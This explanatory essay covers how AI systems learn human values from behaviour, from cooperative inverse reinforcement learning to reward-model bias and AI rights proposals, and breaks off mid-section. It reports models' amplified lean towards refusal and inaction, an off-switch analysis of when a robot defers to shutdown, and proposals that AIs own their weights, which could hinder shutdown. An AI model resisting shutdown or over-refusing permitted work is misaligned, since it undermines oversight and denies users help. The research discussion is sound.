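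A machine that copies what people do also copies their mistakes. If it imitates a driver who brakes late, it will brake late too. A machine that infers that the driver wants to avoid collisions can brake earlier, and can apply that goal on roads the driver never used.

Ng and Russell already saw that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good and so fits anything a person does. To choose among the functions that fit, they used a rule of thumb and looked for one that made the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

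### A machine with a reason to ask

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the rewards it infers. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Silent watching is also a slow way to learn, because someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot is still on the heat.

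"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible functions, much as Dewey proposed, and updates their probabilities as it observes the human. The robot gains by asking questions and the human gains by teaching, although neither behavior is programmed in.

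In the paper's main example, the human first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer a strong preference from two staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In total, making two staples first yields 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and making one of each first yields 51 of each, worth 51. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

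People who know a machine is learning from them thus have a reason to choose differently than they would alone, and the machine has to allow for this. The researchers also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot learned the reward function better from teaching demonstrations, which visited other good spots as well as the best one, than from "expert" demonstrations, which went straight to the best spot and stayed there. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games, which also works when the human is not perfectly rational.

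The same uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, proposing the plan is worth 7 on average, because the human will switch the robot off when the plan is bad.

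Real people sometimes make the wrong decision. If the human does so with probability e, proposing the plan is worth 7 − 10e, which beats acting at once only when e is below 30%. In this example, the robot should defer only when the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that was 95% sure of its plan would defer only to someone who made the wrong decision less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

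To use a person's decision as evidence of what they value, a machine needs an estimate of how often, and in what way, that person's choices differ from what they want. This complicates an otherwise attractive argument for building machines that are uncertain about human values.

### Cake, salad and temptation

Suppose someone takes cake over salad 70% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The Bradley-Terry formula treats the whole 0.85 as the difference in value between cake and salad. If temptation or habit also affects the choice, then

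value gap + bias = 0.85

The person's choices fit a gap of +0.85 with no bias, which would mean the person prefers cake. They fit equally well with a gap of −0.5 and a bias of 1.35 toward cake, which would mean the person prefers salad but often gives in to temptation. Observing another ten thousand lunches would give a more precise estimate of the 0.85 but would not show how to divide it between preference and bias.

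Suppose an observer has the same person order a week ahead instead, and the person chooses cake only 38% of the time (log-odds of −0.5). Several explanations still fit both results.

| Explanation | Value gap | Bias at the counter | Bias a week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers salad but feels tempted at the counter | −0.5 | +1.35 | 0 |
| Prefers cake but tries to seem disciplined when planning | +0.85 | 0 | −1.35 |
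| Values both equally, with a bias in each situation | 0 | +0.85 | −0.5 |

Each new situation in which a person makes a choice adds one equation and one more unknown. Competing explanations of the person's choices also call for different help. An assistant that concluded the person wanted salad would stock the fridge with salad, while one that concluded they wanted cake would stock it with cake.

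### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns values into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They assume that the observer can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

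Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of both the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person values nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
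- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

A few extra lines can turn a program that describes the person's behaviour into any of these absurd explanations. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than that program, and the absurd ones are always among the simplest.

A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. It also depends on judgements that differ between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the program is longer but do not prove it. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this, because if the sensible explanation were as short as the absurd ones, simplicity would still give no reason to prefer it.

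They also show that any explanation of someone's behaviour has a mirror image of about the same length. The mirror image reverses every value and assumes the person acts to satisfy the reversed values as little as possible. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. A machine that relied on simplicity would have no reason to choose a sensible account of the person's values over one in which they want the opposite of everything they seem to want.

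The argument applies only to "reasonable" programming languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely, because a language could have a one-character command for the right answer. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones still doesn't identify the right answer.

People infer one another's values every day, and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. In their view, people don't get these assumptions from observation alone, so a machine would need them built in.

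### When the theory of choice is right

Even an observer who knows exactly how values lead to choices is left with some ambiguity about what a person's values are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity remains for several types of data.

Suppose a reward function adds five points whenever someone enters the kitchen and subtracts five when they leave. Each completed visit adds nothing overall, so the function predicts the same behaviour as one without those points. The exact version, called potential shaping, also adjusts for the lower weight of later rewards. Comparing whole days would not reveal the extra points, but comparing short clips could, because a clip that ends just after the person enters would score five points higher.

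Noise can also be informative, since the Bradley-Terry formula uses inconsistent choices to estimate how much options differ in value. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 3, then B is better than a coin toss between A and C, which we couldn't infer from the ranking alone. The inference works only if people's mistakes follow the formula.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine acts in the environment where it learned, because the competing reward functions lead to the same behaviour there. It becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and to Y the other half, and someone's choices show that the action is worth 2 on average. X and Y could be worth 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. If the action later leads to X every time, its value could be 4, 2 or 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that for many types of data, the learned reward for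 an action can take any value once the action's consequences change.

Skalse and colleagues suggest combining different types of data or observing people in several environments. This can reduce the ambiguity about rewards, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The proofs also assume that the theory of human choice is correct, an assumption Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to hold perfectly in practice.

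### Hidden context

Reward models have an additional difficulty because they usually learn from many people at once. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, which instructions they received, or a passing mood.

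One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose information about the grants is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

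Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is compared equally often. This ranking can differ from both the ranking by average value and the majority's preference, as an invented example with three styles of answer shows.

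| | Detailed | Summary | One line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The detailed answer has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it in each comparison with the other two. But the reward model ranks the summary first, because everybody prefers the summary to the one-line answer. If developers removed one-line answers from the data, the model would rank the detailed answer first. A reward model's ranking of two options can therefore depend on whether the data includes a third.

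Raters can exploit this. If the 60% who like detail pretended to prefer a one-line answer to a summary, the summary's average would drop to 40% and the detailed answer would win.

When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cared.

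Developers can at least detect the problem. The researchers trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop was a sign that something outside the text was influencing the judgements.

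The ranges also made the reward models safer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful reply to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) above a safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### Missing and extra features

A learner can also go wrong because it represents the world differently from the people it learns from. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person tries to teach a robot arm to keep away from their body. The robot can't represent distance from a person, but it can represent distance from a laptop. The two distances are correlated in the demonstrations, so the robot learns to avoid the laptop. If the person then walked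 round the table, the robot would still avoid the laptop but might pass right next to the person.

One defence is for the robot to learn less from behaviour it can't explain. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a robot that estimates how well its known features explain a person's correction and changes its behaviour less when they explain it poorly. This greatly reduced unintended learning when people corrected something the robot could not represent. But it offers little protection in the laptop case, because the laptop explains the demonstrations well, and more demonstrations of the same kind make the robot more confident.

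The opposite problem occurs when a learner has features that people don't use. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested a simulated arm whose true reward depended on reaching a target with little effort. The learner also received the arm's joint angles and speeds, which happened to correlate with the preferences it was trained on. Removing these irrelevant features generally improved the result, but it did not help in a simulated feeding task, where the misleading correlation involved a feature that did matter.

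*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a well-known example from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. The invented model that rewarded citations along with clarity had the same problem, because citations and clarity usually rose together.

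An AI that notices traits people overlook is especially prone to this problem, because each extra trait is another possible explanation for people's choices. Noticing more traits helps the AI only if it can also tell which ones people were responding to.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models attribute a person's choices to a value or to a surface feature when both fit the evidence equally well. They imagine a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. All of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could learn to look for doctors who give good explanations or for family doctors.

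In the benchmark, a model reads a series of choices by one user and then predicts the next one. The researchers combined eleven values, such as justice, tradition and avoiding harm, with surface features such as formal or informal language. In the examples, the preferred value always appears with the same feature. The final question swaps the features. One of their legal scenarios works like this:

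| | One option | The other option | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, frequent updates | Corrects past errors, few updates | The first |
| Final question | Avoids harm, few updates | Corrects past errors, frequent updates | The model must predict |

A model that infers that the user cares about avoiding harm should predict the first option in the final question, and one that infers that the user likes frequent updates should predict the second. The researchers created 400 combinations across eight areas, including healthcare, finance and education, and wrote 12,000 test prompts for each model.

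The nine models followed the value only 30% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 50%, so the models were systematically choosing the surface feature. The rate ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models followed the value slightly less often overall. Lengthening the list of examples to 40 made no difference, as one would expect, since every extra example supported both explanations equally. The rate also varied by value, with models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%.

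Ashkinaze and colleagues then told models to go by the user's underlying values and not by shallow preferences, but the rate rose only to 33%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%, apparently because the models' explanations often focused on the surface features.

The models could recognise the values. In a separate test, researchers told them which value a user preferred but not which option expressed it, and they chose the matching option 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. The main obstacle therefore seems to be inferring which value lies behind a set of choices. However, this easier test also had no earlier choices suggesting that the user liked a particular surface feature, and the lack of that distraction may explain some of the difference between the two tests.

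A score of 30% is not clearly bad, because the examples support both explanations and some users do care more about frequent updates than about an abstract principle. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always reasonable. Their human participants checked the materials but didn't take the main test, so people might also have followed the surface feature quite often. All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The benchmark is best read as a measure of a model's default interpretation of ambiguous evidence, which for these models was usually that users care about the more visible trait.

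### Assumptions, questions and reasons

Defenders of value learning can accept all these results and still think the problem is manageable. The impossibility proofs apply to a learner that has no information about people except their choices, and developers don't have to build a learner with that limitation.

The most direct reply is to state assumptions about human error and build them in. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend this, and describe earlier work that inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. In the cake example, assuming that choices made a week ahead are free of temptation gives a single answer, a value gap of −0.5. But if the assumption is wrong, the answer can be wrong too. If someone orders salad in advance to impress a colleague, their assistant could keep choosing salad for them for years, even if they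 prefer cake. Whether a machine should correct for a bias it has found is a separate question.

Better questions can also help. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from a method for detecting which features a person's teaching has left unclear, and looks at how a robot should then ask about them. In the benchmark scenario, a model would learn more from one question that separated avoiding harm from frequent updates than from 40 examples in which the two always go together.

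*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the power and the limits of this approach. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. An AI sees the choices but not the results. Suppose the options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, but the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then sees success rates of 60% and 80%, and acts exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed that often. An AI that only sees the choices can do no better than guess which of the two users it is watching.

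An AI can sometimes detect a user's bias by intervening in the outcomes of their choices. If it makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give the option up. A user with strong enough confirmation bias will keep choosing it, because they discount evidence against what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of forced failures can identify this bias to any desired accuracy, as long as the user is already confident enough in the option. The same test can reveal nothing about a fixed bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs, such as overlooking some successes but recognising every failure. The proof also assumes that the AI knows how the user turns beliefs into choices. Each forced failure also sets the user back, and few people would want an assistant that sabotaged their plans to find out how they react.

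Asking people for their reasons may be more acceptable. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning allows this, since the robot can ask questions and the human can explain. The benchmark also suggests that explanations could help a lot, because models that struggled to infer a user's value did well once someone told them what it was.

People's explanations of their choices are also behaviour, and they too need interpreting. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people often fail to see their own biases. In one older experiment, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A learner that trusts explanations assumes that people are mostly sincere and know why they act. This is often reasonable, and probably better than assuming that every choice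 is correct.

### Reading an AI's values from its choices

The argument about planners and rewards applies to any behaviour, including a language model's. A model that avoids questions with unwelcome answers may place a high value on users' comfort, or it may value honesty but have a trained habit of avoiding such questions. The same choices fit both descriptions. Researchers who subtract position bias from a model's scores also make a normative assumption, that being listed first adds nothing to an option's value. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but it is harder to say whether GPT-4o's unequal exchange rates between lives express its values or a bias in how it answers.

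Researchers have two advantages when studying models rather than people. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times with small changes, which they can't do with a person who remembers earlier ones. They can also examine the model's internal workings.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate why this second advantage matters with a poker player called Alice, who has a strong hand and calls. She may want to win money. Or she may think, from her opponent Bob's confident play, that he has the better cards, and call because she wants him to win and hopes to charm him. Her call looks the same either way. If someone could see that the procedure in her head estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, the first explanation would be far more likely.

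Researchers can try to separate a language model's values from its biases by tracing which internal signals lead to a choice, but they would still need to establish what each signal represents. A probe that predicts which task Gemma will choose might be detecting how much Gemma values the task, or a bias that makes Gemma choose it regardless of how much it values it.

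## Which human tendencies an AI should learn

Even if researchers could separate people's values from their biases, developers would still have to decide what an AI should do with each. Whether an AI is wrong to judge differently from most people depends on what it is meant to do. For example, a program that forecasts elections should reproduce voters' prejudices, while one that screens job applicants should not.

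Researchers have proposed several targets for an AI's preferences. An AI could match the choices people actually make, or aim for what they would want if they were better informed. It could follow standards that suit its role. It could also keep harmless preferences of its own, with bargaining and law to settle any conflicts. These proposals differ on whether an AI should have certain tendencies that people and models share, such as a reluctance to act.

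### A stronger pull towards doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several language models with 285 people, a representative US sample, on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose unethical practices. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

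404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. Averaged over both versions of the questions, the models were more altruistic than people (about 75% against 50%) and leaned about 25 points towards inaction. A researcher who used only one version would have found either near-perfect altruism or no difference from people.

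The models also had a bias towards the word "no". The researchers asked both whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they were wrong not to do it. The resulting gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final experiment on where these biases come from. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the base version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. This suggests that chatbot training causes the biases, at least in Llama.

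*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 218 pairs of scenarios and eight models. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. The friend waits for the driver's instruction in the first version, and will go ahead unless the driver objects in the second. A model that declines to intervene in either version leaves the deer suffering in the first and lets it die quickly in the second, so its answers don't follow from a view about which outcome is better.

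Models chose inaction in both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs. In each of three model families, the larger model did so less often. Llama's rate fell from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it chose to intervene in both versions in 23% of pairs, which is just as inconsistent.

These rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers from different schools disagreed. The average rate was 30% for those scenarios and 17% for a random sample of the original pool. "No" also meant inaction in every question, so a model with a general bias towards "no" would appear to have omission bias.

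### Human answers to questions about risk

Models also reproduce some well-known human inconsistencies about money. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. One question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more, and most people take the sure gain. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, and most people gamble. Yet both parts offer the same final choice, between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

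Six of the questions, including this one, were about preferences, and ten were about beliefs, such as how much to infer from a small sample. Bini and colleagues counted an answer as human-like if it matched the usual human mistake, and as rational if it followed expected utility theory and the laws of probability. The table shows how many questions each of the four main models answered each way more than half the time.

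| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

More advanced models tended to be more human-like about preferences and more rational about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. This fits the earlier finding that larger models are closer to people in how they discount future money.

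Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct answers about probability. They did not test either explanation. The models' training text may also have included these twelve questions, which are old and famous, along with the usual human answers.

Telling a model to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility theory made its answers slightly more rational. Giving that instruction means assuming that expected utility is the right standard. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that correcting a bias always involves choosing a standard. People prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to an equivalent one with a 10% death rate. That is a logical error, but a doctor may reasonably mention survival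 to give a frightened patient hope. Someone has to decide which outcome is best before judging whether a bias works well.

### Matching the choices people make

The best argument for copying people's choices is that nobody else has to decide what is good for them. A developer who "corrects" a user's choices may just be replacing the user's tastes with the developer's own. Researchers can also check the result by testing whether the AI predicts choices it hasn't seen.

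People's choices include mistakes they would want to avoid. Raters often miss errors in fluent answers, so an AI that matched their choices would accept too many errors. People's short-term and long-term preferences can also conflict, as when someone wants to watch another episode tonight but get more sleep this year, and it is unclear which preference the AI should follow.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI partly shapes users' preferences. If developers judge an AI only by whether users get what they ask for, it can do well by changing what they ask for. A news app could satisfy its readers by finding stories they care about or by making them care about whatever is cheapest to supply.

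### Whose choices are typical

"Typical human judgement" also hides a great deal of disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to an open question about how an AI should behave. A researcher coded each answer for the values it mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned in 49% of answers, followed by friendly helpfulness (23%), practical usefulness and politeness (22% each), and safety (21%).

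Even the people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted every side of an issue, while others wanted sourced claims that experts agree on. Some trusted scientific methods such as peer review. Others wanted facts even if unpopular, and rejected "political correctness" or censorship. An answer that gave only the expert consensus could please those who wanted expert agreement but look like censorship to those who wanted facts regardless of their popularity.

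People openly disagreed about other traits. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. A model built for the average preference might be too human for some users and too robotic for others. Many people also attached conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A rater who only picks the better of two answers cannot express such conditions.

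Answers averaged 40 words, so the percentages measure only what came to mind. The 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still want AI to be truthful. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between values mean little. The disagreements over guardrails and human-like behaviour are harder to dismiss, because people raised both subjects unprompted and took opposite sides.

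### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is meant to keep an AI from copying people's mistakes by having it act on the wishes they would share if they were wiser and better informed. Its main attraction is that it allows for moral progress without a complete written list of human values. It also lets an AI correctly disagree with people, for example by marking down an answer for an error that raters missed but would have cared about.

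The essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* objects that the procedure is too loosely defined to rely on. Nobody can currently check whether idealised wishes would converge, or if so, on only one answer. The result may also depend on whose wishes the AI starts from, for example whether it includes people with severe dementia.

The essay proposes evolutionary psychology as a clearer account of what people value and when they go wrong. Human instincts evolved in conditions very unlike modern life, so they are most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations. Evolutionary psychology could help explain where a tendency came from, but it doesn't settle whether the tendency is a mistake. For example, contraception defeats the evolutionary purpose of sex, but most people who use it would not call that an error.

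### Preferences labelled as preferences

To correct people's mistakes, an AI needs some way to distinguish a mistake from a preference. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI should learn people's preferences directly, labelled as preferences, rather than learn their biases, labelled as biases, and deduce the preferences from behaviour. An AI that knows only people's preferences has to offer them something they want to get their cooperation, whereas one that knows only their biases can exploit those and give nothing in return. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, applies this argument to AIs at every level of power and alignment.

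They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, and five describe which tricks work on the user, such as cliffhangers. Each video has ten matching numbers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

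chance of watching to the end = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

value to the user of watching = 10 − 100 × Δ_R²

Zero is the value of whatever the user would otherwise have done. A recommender that knew all ten of the user's numbers got its videos watched about 77% of the time but left users worse off, by about 2.4 a day. One that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got its videos watched only 46% of the time but left users better off, by about 3. The distances in this table are illustrative and roughly reproduce those averages.

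| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of watching | Value if watched | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most enjoyable | 0.035 | 0.740 | 46% | +6.5 | +3.0 |
| Most likely to be watched | 0.131 | 0.131 | 77% | −3.1 | −2.4 |

Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that started with half of this information. The one given only preferences did the least harm at first, and the one given only weaknesses did more. But both kept learning from what the user watched, and both moved towards the −2.4 of the recommender given all the information. Starting with preferences therefore delays the harm, which comes from the recommender's objective of getting videos watched whether or not users benefit.

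The simulation also supplies the labels that separate preferences from weaknesses, and getting those labels is the hard part. Viewing records alone could not provide them, because preferences and weaknesses affect watching in exactly the same way. Developers would need normative assumptions, such as that moral values should outrank tastes. Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to add these assumptions gradually and correct them as they see what the AI does. Until they finish, the AI is only partly aligned.

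Correct labels also don't keep biases hidden for long. In the earlier cake example, an AI with accurate information about how much the person valued cake and salad could infer the strength of the temptation from their choices at the counter. The advice is therefore most useful for systems with little data on a person's behaviour. A recommender that tracks someone every day will learn what tempts them anyway, so its developers need to give it a better goal.

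Some tendencies may not have a correct label. A person who refuses to kill one patient to save five may be showing omission bias, or may believe that killing is worse than letting die. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

### Standards that suit the job

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should stop treating preferences as the basic target. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no single scale for comparing, say, loyalty with honesty. A utility function would then include a trade-off that the person never made. They propose that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A narrow system would follow the norms of its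 task, and a general assistant the ideal of a good assistant.

Human professions already work somewhat like this. A good accountant serves the client's interests but won't falsify the books, even if the client wants that. Role standards also make disagreement easier to live with, because people can accept the same rules for accountants without sharing a view of the good life. Different AI systems can also follow different rules, so a companion app could sound human while a tax assistant did not.

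The proposal is weakest for general assistants, which do so many jobs that "be a good assistant" may give them little guidance. Someone also has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. Participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study disagreed about guardrails, the kind of rule a general assistant needs.

### Preferences an AI could keep

Some differences may not need correcting. Choosing a question about fungi over one about a broken printer does little harm as long as the model still helps fix the printer when a user needs it. Training away every such preference would take effort and might have side effects.

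Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, address a much harder case, in which capable AIs have goals that conflict with human ones. They argue that by default the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does. These invented payoffs to one side show the structure:

| | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
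|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Each side gets one more point by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both would have got 3 from peace. To change this, *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. A right not to be harmed needlessly would have little effect by itself. Economic rights would allow many small trades over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to far exceed those from conflict. They aim to protect people, not to improve the welfare of AIs.

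Suppose future trade adds 2 points for each side if both keep the peace. Keeping the peace with a peaceful partner then earns 5 points, while attacking one earns only 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which earns 1 point instead of 0. So trade can make peace stable, but only if each side also has reason to trust the other.

Trade also protects people only while they have something the AI wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers the worry that a superintelligent AI might accept a contract and later abandon it, and replies that AIs would also need the contract for protection against one another. It goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing that AIs have inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. This could make a dangerous system much harder to retrain or shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026)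 responds to the fear that AI rights would outlaw an off-switch. It argues that human rights conflict all the time, and that the law could balance AI rights against human safety in a similar way.

The evolutionary psychology essay rejects AI rights altogether, because people can try to build AIs that want nothing for themselves and because rights could give a partly aligned AI power that it couldn't have taken. These are good reasons not to grant rights early, but they are less helpful if alignment has already failed, which is the situation Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

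### One tendency, four verdicts

The models' stronger lean towards inaction shows how much depends on the target.

| Target | Is the lean a fault? |
|---|---|
| People's actual choices | Yes, because it is stronger than people's. Developers should reduce it to the human level, not remove it. |
| Better-informed wishes | It depends on whether people would still distinguish doing harm from allowing it after careful thought. |
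| Standards for the role | It depends on the job. |
| Harmless preferences of its own | Yes, because it affects advice that people rely on. |

Lee and colleagues use medical advice as an example of a job in which a preference for inaction would clearly be a fault. A model might advise one patient to go ahead with surgery that is already scheduled, but advise another, whose health is the same but who has no appointment, not to arrange it. An agent with access to someone's bank account, however, probably should favour inaction when its instructions are unclear.

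The bias towards "no" is easier to correct than the lean towards inaction, because developers don't first have to agree on a target. People barely show this bias, and nobody who thought carefully would want advice to change with the wording of a question. No job requires it, and it can mislead users.

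## Predicting and changing what a model prefers

Once developers have decided which of a model's preferences to correct, they need to find out what trade-offs it makes and then change them. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model. Medical diagnosis is a good domain for checking its answer, because a few numbers can describe how the model trades missed diseases against false alarms.

### The cost of a missed diagnosis

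In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of patients to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (with both minimal and high reasoning). The models had to decide whether each patient had a condition such as diabetes or structural heart disease, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they estimated the probability of the condition. The researchers needed both answers because a diagnosis alone doesn't show why the model made it. A model may diagnose heart disease because it rates the disease as likely, or because it rates it as unlikely but treats a missed case as very harmful.

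If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs of the three actions are

diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP

rule out: p × c_FN

defer: c_defer

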